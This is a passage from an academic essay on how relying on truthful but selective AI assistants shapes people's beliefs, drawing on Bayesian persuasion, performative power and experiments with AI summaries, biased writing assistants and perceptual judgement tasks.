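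Telling people how accurate a source is may have much less effect. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for a perceptual judgement, the probability that each person was over 21. An AI system then predicted whether the person was over 21, and participants could revise their answer. About half also learned that the system was right 76% of the time and saw its success rates for each age group in every round, but they revised their answers in much the same way as the others.

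On average, participants moved 0.07 towards the AI, but people who confidently disagreed with it moved much more than people who were unsure. Among those almost certain that someone was under 21, the mean probability of "over" rose from 0.025 to 0.318 after the AI said "over". People who leaned only slightly towards "under" moved by about 0.08. Bayes' rule implies the opposite pattern. Given the system's real success rates, someone at 0.025 should have gone to about 0.07 and someone at 0.45 to about 0.69. (This rough calculation assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the participant's, which is doubtful when both are judging the same photograph.) Kovach and colleagues get a better fit from a rule in which people move part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with the recommendation. That rule is close to the weighting model, except that people who already agree stay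 where they are.

Relying on the AI improved participants' accuracy overall, from 61.8% before its recommendation to 66.2% after. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so most participants would have done even better if they had always followed it.

### Many people, one source

In reviewing work on multiple advisers, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that when many people judge the same thing independently, their random errors tend to cancel out when their judgments are averaged. If they all rely on the same source, that source's error stays in the average.

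For an illustration, suppose that people's unaided guesses are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20 points, meaning roughly that a typical guess is 20 points out. Suppose also that the source's error has a standard deviation of 10, and that everyone gives it a weight of 0.6. The typical error of the group's average is then:

| Number of people | No source | One source for everyone | A separate source for each person |
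|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Relying on a common source halves each person's error but triples the error of a hundred people's average. However many people there are, 0.6 × 10 = 6 points of the source's error remain in the average. Each person has good reason to consult the source, but the group's average would be more accurate if nobody did. Relying on separate sources with independent errors does not harm the average in this way.

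Majority votes can be more forgiving than averages. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a shared cause of error leaves a lasting chance of a wrong majority only if it can make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that 40% of voters follow a source and the others are right 90% of the time. When the source is wrong, 54% of the voters are still right, and a large electorate will almost certainly get the right result. If 60% follow the source, only 36% are right, and adding voters makes the wrong result more certain. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

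Sharing information appears to have a modest effect in real forecasting data. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed a forecasting tournament in which team members could see each other's forecasts. Two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two from different teams, while forecasters who had only their training in common showed no such increase. Team membership may not have been random, so sharing may not have caused the difference. In a group experiment, *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) found that a bias shared by the whole group was the clearest predictor of poor performance.

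*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single authoritative source that many individuals consult privately. This makes an AI model different from a teammate and could make matters worse. If Ana's neighbour also tells her that crime is the town's main problem, she will probably take this as independent confirmation, even though he may have got the idea from the same assistant.

But two people who use the same chatbot don't necessarily get the same answer. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it. They reused the chatbot's words and ideas, yet the study detected no convergence across participants. A chatbot that adapts its answers to each user may be more like the separate sources in the table than the common source, at least when people ask for advice rather than a number.

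### Control without command

Someone whose advice is nearly always accepted can control decisions without having the right to make them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In its model, a subordinate recommends a project to his boss. She can overrule him, but if she knows nothing about the projects, she does better to approve his choice than to risk picking a worse one. If she is informed with probability *E* and he with probability *e*, his recommendation settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, if *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, he controls 81% of decisions, even though she can still overrule him. An overloaded boss has less time to inform herself, so she loses more control.

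Ana, too, has the final say over what she believes, but she seldom has the information to reject the assistant's answers sensibly. The comparison is weaker on motive. The subordinate recommends the project he likes best, and the boss loses out to the extent that their interests differ, whereas Ana's assistant has no favourite. But the boss approves his proposal because he knows more than she does, and that reason would hold even if he had no interests of his own.

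Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner offer a way to measure such control without asking about motives at all. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(z(i), z_f(i)\big)\big]$$

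Here *n* is the number of people, *F* is the set of changes the firm could make, and *d* measures distance. For each person *i*, *z*(*i*) describes her as she is now and *z_f*(*i*) describes her as she would be if the firm made change *f*. The formula averages the expected distance between these two descriptions over everyone, then takes the highest average any change could produce (strictly, the least upper bound).

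Suppose that four users of Ana's assistant rate the seriousness of crime from 0 to 100, and that a different mix of stories would shift their ratings by 12, 8, 4 and 0 points. The average shift is 6, so the company's performative power (*P*) over these ratings is at least 6. Studying any single change gives only a lower bound, because another change might move people further. In the weighting model, if everyone gives the source a weight of 0.6 and the company can shift its answer by at most 10 points, *P* is exactly 6.

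An investigator can measure a company's performative power without knowing what the company wants or whether it gets it, so a company with no opinion about crime could have as much of this power as one running a campaign. Hardt and colleagues devised the measure for competition policy, and their examples include how long viewers spend on a type of video. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the idea to traffic forecasts that alter the traffic. Using the measure for beliefs is an extension, but the definition allows *z* to describe anything measurable. In the market model of Hardt and colleagues, competition and outside options reduce a firm's power, and two firms with interchangeable services can each end up with none. This suggests that Ana's assistant has more power over her than over someone who also reads a newspaper with different coverage.

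*P* depends on which changes of answer one allows. If these include false answers, *P* partly measures the power to deceive. Allowing only changes from one truthful answer to another brings *P* closer to measuring influence through reliance, though the prominence or repetition of a story could still explain part of the shift in belief.

### What the models leave out

Because these models don't need a motive, they show that reliance is enough for influence, but they can't show whether a particular influence is innocent. The adviser in Liu and Sinchaisri's model chooses a recommendation to bring the listener's decision close to a target, which may be the truth or the adviser's own objective. The listener combines the answers the same way in both cases. Economists' models of "Bayesian persuasion" do include a motive, by giving the sender a reason to reveal some things and not others.

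The weighting and learning models also assume that the person consults the source. In some rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's advice. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice, and three obtained it every time. To use illustrative numbers again, someone who gives a source a weight of 0.6 but consults it on only half of her questions takes on 30% of its error on average. None of the models explains why she began to consult the source or what would make her stop.

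None of these models covers attention, which is the most important omission in Ana's case. In a judge–adviser experiment, the experimenter chooses the question and the adviser answers it. The assistant's mix of stories may have led Ana to a question that the assistant never answered.

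## What a truthful source selects and how it words it

Suppose that ten things worth knowing happen in Ana's town one Tuesday. Two are burglaries, and the other eight, including a council vote to end the evening buses, are not crimes. Her assistant reports every crime it finds but only a quarter of everything else, because the local websites it draws on do much the same. On Wednesday, Ana reads about the two burglaries and two other events. Everything she reads is true, but if she takes it as a fair sample, she will think that crime makes up half of what happens in the town, when the real share is a fifth.

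### How a true answer can tilt a picture

An omission can change the standard Ana uses as well as the facts she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to choose food for its healthiness rather than its taste. The labels are accurate but don't mention taste. Similarly, a year of items about burglaries may lead Ana to judge her town by its safety rather than by how easily people without cars can get around.

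The order of the items may matter too, because people tend to remember what they read first and to judge later information against it. On busy mornings Ana may read only the first two items and miss whatever the assistant puts third.

Some events also produce more news than others. A burglary can make the news when it happens, when the police arrest someone and when the case reaches court, while a council vote usually makes it once. Forty burglaries could give Ana 120 items in a year. She may overcount the burglaries by assuming that each item reports a new one. She may also find burglaries easy to recall and take that ease as a sign that they are common. Psychologists call this the *availability heuristic*, and *CogBias* (2026), which tests language models for human biases, traces it to experiments that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1973. The overcounting clearly depends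 on Ana's reliance on the assistant, but the availability effect may come from repetition alone.

The assistant must also choose its words. "Burglaries rose by 50% last month" and "there were three burglaries last month, up from two" can both be true, but the first sounds like a crime wave. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, the same health programme can be described as saving 200 people out of 600 or as letting 400 die, and people's willingness to take risks depends on which description they read. *CogBias* cites a review of many such experiments that found moderate effects. Influencing people through wording comes close to breaking the first condition for a reliance-only case, which rules out wording that suggests something false. It's hard to say exactly when an alarming but accurate percentage breaks this condition.

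Finally, the assistant uses a default for anything Ana doesn't specify. She asks what happened yesterday, which favours a single event such as a burglary over a gradual change such as ten years of worsening bus services. Defaults can even affect the question, as when a search engine suggests how to finish it. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) took 20 gender-biased statements for each of two questionnaires from real Google autocomplete suggestions, including the Spanish for "men suppress their feelings". Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School argues in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (2026) that language models push people towards conventional choices because they predict whatever is most likely. If she is right, Ana's assistant will tend to select what usually counts as local news, which includes a lot of crime.

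### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much someone can achieve just by choosing what another person will find out. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

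If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three in every seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
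|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the defendant is guilty:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 0.7} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

That is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants. She does this even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. She also knows that half the people she convicts are innocent. (The model assumes that she convicts when the odds are exactly even. A prosecutor who didn't want to depend on that could aim for a probability of 0.51 and still win about 59 convictions.)

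The judge reasons correctly. Averaged over all the defendants, the probability she assigns to guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this average stays the same under any investigation whose design she knows. The prosecutor can't raise it, but he can design the investigation so that her belief reaches the threshold for conviction as often as possible. When the result points to innocence, she becomes certain that the defendant is innocent, but he loses no convictions this way because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

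The prosecutor needs that threshold because if the judge instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, no choice of investigation would raise the average fine. But many ordinary decisions do have thresholds. For example, Ana can vote for only one candidate, even though her worry about crime can vary by degree.

This evidence does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number she would have gotten right by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

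### The same rule with no purpose behind it

Now suppose that nobody designed the investigation to win convictions. The police laboratory bought a test because it was cheap, and the test happens to catch every guilty person and implicate three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows these rates, so she should reason exactly as before, and she will convict the same 60 people, 30 of them innocent. Bayes' rule takes into account the test's error rates but not why the test has them.

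The prosecutor and the laboratory respond differently when the judge changes her behaviour. Suppose she decides to convict only when guilt is at least 60% likely. A prosecutor who can redesign his investigation will cut its false alarms from three in seven innocent defendants to two in seven, which raises the probability of guilt to 0.6 and wins him 50 convictions. The laboratory's test does not change, so a result that points to guilt still makes guilt only 50% likely, and she acquits everyone. Someone who learns of a fixed slant can correct for it once, but an opponent will respond to each correction with a new slant. This also suggests that outsiders can look for a purpose by checking whether a system's selection changes to keep up with its users' resistance.

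Ana is in one respect worse off than the judge, who knows how the evidence reached her. If Ana knew that her assistant reported every crime and a quarter of everything else, she could count each of the other items four times and get back to two crimes in ten events. Without that knowledge, she is wrong by the same amount whether a campaign group wrote the rule or nobody did. She may be less likely to suspect a rule that nobody wrote, because there is no one whose motives might put her on guard, whereas a judge expects a prosecutor to want convictions. Slants that nobody intended needn't all point the same way, though, so they may partly cancel out for someone who uses several assistants, provided the assistants don't share their sources.

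Real summarising software can have a rule of this kind. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of consumer reviews give too much weight to fake ones. The software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews produce more of these because they resemble one another more than genuine ones do. On this account, nobody programmed the software to favour fakes. But a shopper who relies on the summary still isn't in a reliance-only case. The second condition requires that nobody acting through the source has an aim for the person's views, and people who write fake reviews act through the software to change what shoppers think, though they may not know how much the software helps them.

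### What summaries do to their sources and readers

Language models often change the tone of what they summarise without being told to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary positive, neutral or negative. The label changed for 22% to 26% of the interviews, depending on the model. It changed for about 15% of the reviews with three of the models and for 34.5% with the fourth, the small model Phi-3-mini. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), covered more models and gave an overall figure of 26.4%.

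Most of these changes were moderate. Among the interviews, the most common changes were between negative and neutral, in either direction, and fewer than 1% changed from positive to negative or the reverse. Some of the moderate changes may come from the labelling model, which could easily label the same mildly critical interview negative one time and neutral another. The summaries also resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than its middle or end. That might distort a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints, but many texts put their main point first, and a good summary of those should draw more on the beginning.

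The published study also had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had deliberately chosen summaries that changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the study, such complete reversals made up only 1.6% to 4% of the review summaries, so the average summary probably has a far smaller effect. Although nobody had set the models up to be slanted, a favourable summary of an unfavourable review gives a false impression of that review, so these readers weren't in a reliance-only case either.

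*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with tighter control over what people read. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone given the same topic saw the same 12 results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most people also saw a 100-word AI summary drawn entirely from those results. The researchers slanted summaries by telling the model to mention only benefits or only harms.

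Summaries of the benefits raised people's opinion of the product or practice by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and summaries of the harms lowered it by 0.40. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small. Summaries of the harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of the benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top changed opinions further, but when benefits and harms were considered separately, only the effect for harms was clear.

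Since the summaries added no information, the experiment comes close to showing the effect of selection. It can't fully separate selection from repetition, because people who read the whole page read the selected points twice. Some of the material, which the researchers corrected afterwards, was also factually wrong, so for at least some participants the case fails the first condition as well as the second.

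In the experiment, people who said they generally trusted AI to be accurate moved further towards the summary on most measures, as one would expect if the summary influenced people through their reliance on AI. But the researchers didn't vary trust, and they asked about it only after people had seen the page, so people who trusted AI may have differed from the others in some other way.

Hotel reviews provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides by Quan, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were on average more positive than the reviews themselves. The gap was largest for poorly rated hotels and hotels with few reviews, and shrank towards zero for five-star hotels. Alessa and colleagues had found that summaries of Amazon reviews most often changed praise into something more neutral. A general tendency to make opinions more moderate would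 explain much of both findings, although it doesn't obviously explain the large gap for hotels with few reviews. If Ana's assistant has this tendency, it might summarise a furious public meeting about the buses as "residents discussed changes to evening services", which would be true but would give her no way to tell that anyone was furious.

### Suggestions to people who are writing

People also use language models to write, and the words a model suggests can affect the opinions they later report. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, and it suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. For some,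 the suggestions favored the view that social media is good, and for others, that it's bad. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with the assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph agreeing with the view it was set up to favor. They were also more likely to report that opinion in a survey afterwards.

Jakesch and colleagues planted this slant with hidden instructions. One at the start of the text wasn't enough, because when someone argued strongly for the other side, the model continued in that direction, so the researchers inserted a second just before the writer's latest sentence. So by default, the model largely continued whatever opinion the writer already had. Jakesch and colleagues say that a model may be "opinionated by accident", which is plausible, but their experiment shows how a determined designer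 could slant one deliberately.

A team including Jakesch and his earlier co-author Mor Naaman has since extended the work to more divisive subjects, such as the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and whether people convicted of serious crimes should vote. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, again using an assistant set up to favour one side. People's stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even among people who didn't accept the suggested text.

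Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. This counts against the idea that reliance caused the effect. If people had changed their minds because they trusted the assistant, telling them it was biased should have weakened the effect, unless they ignored the warning. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* gives a different explanation, that people come to believe what they have written. It adds that the suggestions changed opinions more than a ready-made list of arguments did. That explanation doesn't easily account for the people whose opinions changed even though they accepted no suggested text, but perhaps the suggestions still affected what they thought about while they wrote. Either way, an assistant could influence someone like this even if they regarded it as no better than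 a spelling checker, and such a case would fail the third condition.

Naaman called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. "Manipulation" fits his experiment fairly well, since the researchers picked a side and hid that they had. The word would be harder to justify if the slant had come from the training data and nobody had noticed it.

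There is less evidence about assistants that nobody has slanted, and most of it concerns what people write rather than what they believe. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an earlier study in which Indian writers who used an AI system gave more generic or exoticised descriptions of their own festivals and food. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The proportion of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI.

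The 69% figure is neither the share of heavy users who wrote neutral essays nor the share who changed their minds. Only 27 of the 55 people counted as heavy users, meaning roughly that the model had written 40% or more of their essay, and they had chosen to use it that much. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have been happier to let a model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. The random assignment can't rule this out, because it determined who could use the model, not who would use it heavily. Also, a language model judged which essays were neutral.

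Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second study, in which the writers did not choose whether a model revised their work. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, had three newer models revise them in line with an expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models made larger changes than the students and tended to move the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Sometimes they changed the argument even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite.

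These revisions used more positive language than the originals and also more negative language, which doesn't fit the idea that models pull everything towards the middle. So a model can have a consistent slant even without a planted one, but its direction may depend on the task and the topic, and nobody should expect to predict it.

Such slants can reach readers who never used a model themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues also compared pairs of reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review written by a person and one that detection software attributed entirely to AI. The AI reviews scored the papers a full point higher on average. An organiser who relied on them would also learn more about whether others could reproduce the results, but less about whether the research was clear or important. The comparison doesn't show whether any organiser made a different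 decision as a result.

### Some framing is unavoidable

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the first version. She could give both figures, but one would have to come first. A cafeteria manager likewise has to put something at eye level. Some defenders of nudges conclude that deliberately choosing one arrangement over another isn't manipulative, since any arrangement would push people in some direction. Whoever makes Ana's assistant could offer the same defence, since the assistant can't report everything and has to begin somewhere.

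The Stanford Encyclopedia replies with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the train just as the door closes, so that the rival will miss his interview. Jones can't excuse this on the ground that some bumping was inevitable. By the same reasoning, someone who deliberately uses a non-rational influence can't excuse it on the ground that people are always subject to some unintended ones.

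The reply counts against the surgeon only if her choice of words resembles Jones's shove, and her defenders will say that it doesn't, because she wants the patient to get well. Still, the reply shows that she can't justify her choice by inevitability alone and has to defend her aim or her method.

This objection has less force against Ana's assistant. Jones is to blame because he meant to push his rival off the train, and the story assumes that ordinary passengers who jostle each other have done nothing wrong. An assistant that isn't trying to influence Ana's views is more like one of those passengers. The inevitability defence therefore seems strongest where nobody has deliberately chosen the framing, although its proponents designed it to defend people who choose one deliberately.

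The assistant must leave something out, but it needn't leave out three-quarters of everything except crime. Its makers could draw on council minutes as well as news sites, or have each answer list the subjects it skipped. Neither change would make the answer neutral, because someone would still have to decide which subjects to list, but Ana could more easily notice what was missing. A cafeteria customer can at least look at the other shelves, whereas the preferences built into a language model may, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, be hidden from its users and even from its developers.

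Suppose the company tests its assistant, finds that the mix of stories makes people more worried about crime, and keeps the mix because changing it would cost money. The company still doesn't want to worry anyone, but it is now like a train passenger who knows his rucksack hits people whenever he turns round and keeps it on because taking it off is a nuisance. He doesn't mean to hit anyone, but he can no longer say that the bumping is just what happens on a crowded train.

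## Experiments on perceptual judgement

Perceptual judgements, such as Ana's report of a figure in the doorbell clip, are easier to test than her impression of the town, because psychologists can know the right answer to every item and ask for hundreds of judgements in one sitting. Glickman and Sharot ran an unusually extensive series of tests, in which 1,401 participants judged faces, moving dots and photographs. They mainly tested whether a biased AI affects only the answers people give after seeing its answer, or also the judgements they make beforehand.

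### Faces

In the first stage, 50 people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and participants then reported whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Every face was a blend of a sad and a happy expression, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants judged 53% of all arrays to be more sad. Most of this slight bias came from the first block of trials.

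The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again half of them more sad. It classified 65% as more sad. When trained on correct answers, the network got 96% of the new arrays right, so it could do the task well. But the human answers were right only 63% of the time, and when the pictures do little to predict the answers, a network can still improve its score by choosing the more common one. If the answers were random and 53% of them were "more sad", the best prediction would be "more sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this split, it classified every new array as more sad. When the labels were correct but had the same small tilt, the bias stayed at 3 points. So a slight human bias can become a large machine bias without anyone intending it.

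In the last stage, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. They then judged 300 more. For each array they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. In their first answers, they called 50.7% of the first 50 arrays more sad and 61.4% of the last 50. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they couldn't have copied its answer to the same array. By the last 50 arrays, they had closed about three-quarters of the gap between their original 49.9% and the network's 65%.

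Another 50 people did the same task but saw answers from human partners, and their first answers didn't drift. They called 51.5% of arrays more sad, which was not significantly different from the 50.6% when they judged alone. But these partners had called only 54.8% of arrays more sad, so there was much less bias to pick up. The participants also knew that the answers came from people. Either difference could explain why their answers didn't drift.

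### What the label added

To separate the two explanations, Glickman and Sharot gave one more group the network's answers but said they came from a person, and gave another group human answers but said they came from an AI. The table shows how often people in each group changed their answer when the source disagreed with them, and how biased their first answers had become by the end.

| True source | Label | Changed answer after disagreement | First answers "more sad", last block |
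|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | No significant drift |

People who simply reconsidered an array, with no partner at all, changed their answer about 4% of the time.

Participants switched about 18 percentage points more often when an answer was labelled "AI", averaged over the two true sources, but only about 3 points more often when it really came from the AI, averaged over the two labels. They knew little about the algorithm except that the researchers had trained it for the task, so much of their readiness to switch must have come from what they already expected of an AI. This looks like a standing trust that people have in a source before they have seen how it performs. But even people who thought they were dealing with an AI kept their own answer in two disagreements out of three, so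 their trust wasn't the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes.

The result is also a version of the counterfactual test for Ana. The same network's answers had a smaller effect, though still some, when people thought they came from a person. The true source mattered more for the gradual drift than for switching. Glickman and Sharot suggest that a trained network is easier to learn from because its answers are less noisy than a person's. The group that saw human answers labelled as AI also ended up at 54.6%, almost exactly the rate in the answers it had seen.

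The label may affect people differently in other tasks. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026) reports that people choosing between diagnoses weighted human and AI advice differently, although the researchers presented both as equally valid. It suggests that participants may have found the human advice more trustworthy or more socially acceptable. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) modelled how people build up to a decision and found no difference in speed between human and AI advice. Perhaps people expect a machine to be good at averaging 12 faces in half a second but don't expect the same in other tasks.

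### Moving dots

The second experiment used algorithms whose errors the researchers could control exactly. On each trial, 120 participants watched 100 dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they did 30 with each of three algorithms. One always gave the correct percentage. Another overestimated it by 25 percentage points on average. The third made errors that were just as large on average but went in both directions.

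Participants first gave their own estimate. They then chose how much weight the algorithm's answer should have in a joint answer, as in the weighting model. They saw the algorithm's answer only afterwards, so they had to base the weight on their general opinion of the algorithm.

With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates were 2.66 points too high on average, compared with 0.62 when they worked alone. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.03 to 13.48 points. The noisy algorithm had no clear effect on either measure. The increase of about 2 points is small next to the biased algorithm's own bias of 25 points, but 30 trials may have been too few for much learning. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their estimates were 5 points too high on average, and their bias grew by about a point per block.

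Afterwards, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate one well above the biased one, though Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had equally large effects. That calculation compares a shift in one direction with a fall in error, which have no natural common scale, and one of its two versions divides by a starting bias that was close to zero. A firmer sign that people misjudged the influence is that they rated the biased algorithm about the same as the noisy one, when only the biased one had measurably changed their estimates. (Whether influence that people fail to notice is manipulation is a separate matter.)

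### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When prompted for colour photographs of a financial manager, it produced pictures of white men 85% of the time. In the United States, only 44% of financial managers are men of any race. In each of 100 trials, fifty participants saw three of these pictures for 1.5 seconds. Before and after the trials, they viewed sets of six faces, with a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw fractals instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

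Participants were judging what sort of person does a job, so this experiment mostly concerns their picture of the world, though they made the judgement by looking at faces. It resembles Ana's case more closely than the other two experiments do in that no single image of an imaginary manager is false, but the collection is lopsided. It's much less clear that reliance caused the effect. Participants hadn't asked Stable Diffusion who becomes a financial manager, and they may not have taken its images as evidence of anything. Seeing that many white men in suits might have had the same effect if the images had come from a stock-photo catalogue. The control group saw fractals, so comparing the groups can't separate the effect of reliance from that of repetition. A control group that saw the same faces under another label would have helped to do so.

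*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal* (Allan, Azcona et al., 2025) tested a more direct kind of advice about faces. Across four experiments, 782 people chose words for their first impressions of strangers, initially alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before. Recommendations that went against the stereotypes removed the bias and even reversed it, though they influenced people less than the stereotypical ones did. Because the recommendations were on the screen when people chose, the comparison shows how far people followed the advice, but not whether they would have seen the next stranger differently once it was gone.

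The same limit applies to an earlier study of software that reads emotions. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022) showed Japanese students a 30-second video and asked them to rate the person in it from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive) for emotion, facial expression, and words and actions. The students then watched the video again beside a score they understood to be an AI's estimate of the person's emotion. The researchers had rescaled the scores to make them too high or too low.

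The first video showed an angry politician, and 44 students gave her emotion an average rating of 3.2. After the second viewing, students who had seen very negative scores rated her lower than students who had seen neutral ones, but neither group's ratings had changed significantly from its first ratings. The second video, which 36 students watched, showed a cheerful runner. Scores that made him look neutral lowered his ratings significantly, while scores that made him look even happier had no clear effect. In the third test, 17 students watched a neutral job interviewer, and very positive scores raised his ratings. That test had no comparison group, so his ratings might have risen only because students were watching him for a second time.

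The study's statistical evidence is also weaker than its significant results suggest. Each student gave six ratings, and the reported figures imply that the analysis treated them almost as if they came from six different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The most interesting finding is that the scores for emotion also seemed to affect ratings of the person's words and actions. But nobody tested the students afterwards without the scores, and someone who sees "5 out of 100" next to a face may adjust her rating to fit without perceiving the person differently.

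### False answers and true ones

The biased algorithms often gave false answers, so these experiments are not cases of influence through reliance alone. The researchers also misled some participants. Two of the four groups in the faces experiment had false labels, and the "AI algorithm" in the dots experiment was a simple rule that the researchers had written to make particular errors. They deliberately built one of the three algorithms to err in one direction.

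The faces experiment comes closer to showing influence through reliance alone when the network was labelled truthfully. The network's bias came from other people's answers, and nobody had set it up to make anyone see sadness. It was right about 66% of the time, slightly better than the 63% that people in the first stage had managed on their own, so someone who knew both figures would have had a reason to learn from it and would have picked up its bias along with its skill.

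The accurate algorithm for the dots meets the requirement that its answers be true, and it changed what people reported. However, it could have done this by teaching them. Someone who guesses the weight of flour before each weighing will guess better after 30 attempts, even without the scales. She relied on the scales while she learned, because she had no other way to tell what 200 grams felt like, but she depends on them much less afterwards. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) points out that seeing the correct response after each case helps people judge their own accuracy and recognise reliable sources. Participants with the accurate algorithm got this kind of feedback, although they couldn't be certain it was correct.

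Someone who learns to judge weight from kitchen scales that read 50 grams too heavy will learn that error too. People can learn from a source's answers only if they take them seriously, so calling the accurate algorithm's influence "teaching" doesn't rule out reliance. But teaching can influence people without leaving them dependent. Finding out whether participants became dependent here would require testing them later without the algorithm, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effects last.

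None of these experiments used true answers to make perceptual judgements less accurate, but an experiment could do so by selecting which true answers to give. For instance, an algorithm might give correct percentages, but only for displays in which most dots moved right. A participant who took these displays for a fair sample might then come to expect rightward motion, much as Ana came to expect crime.

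### Seeing differently or answering differently

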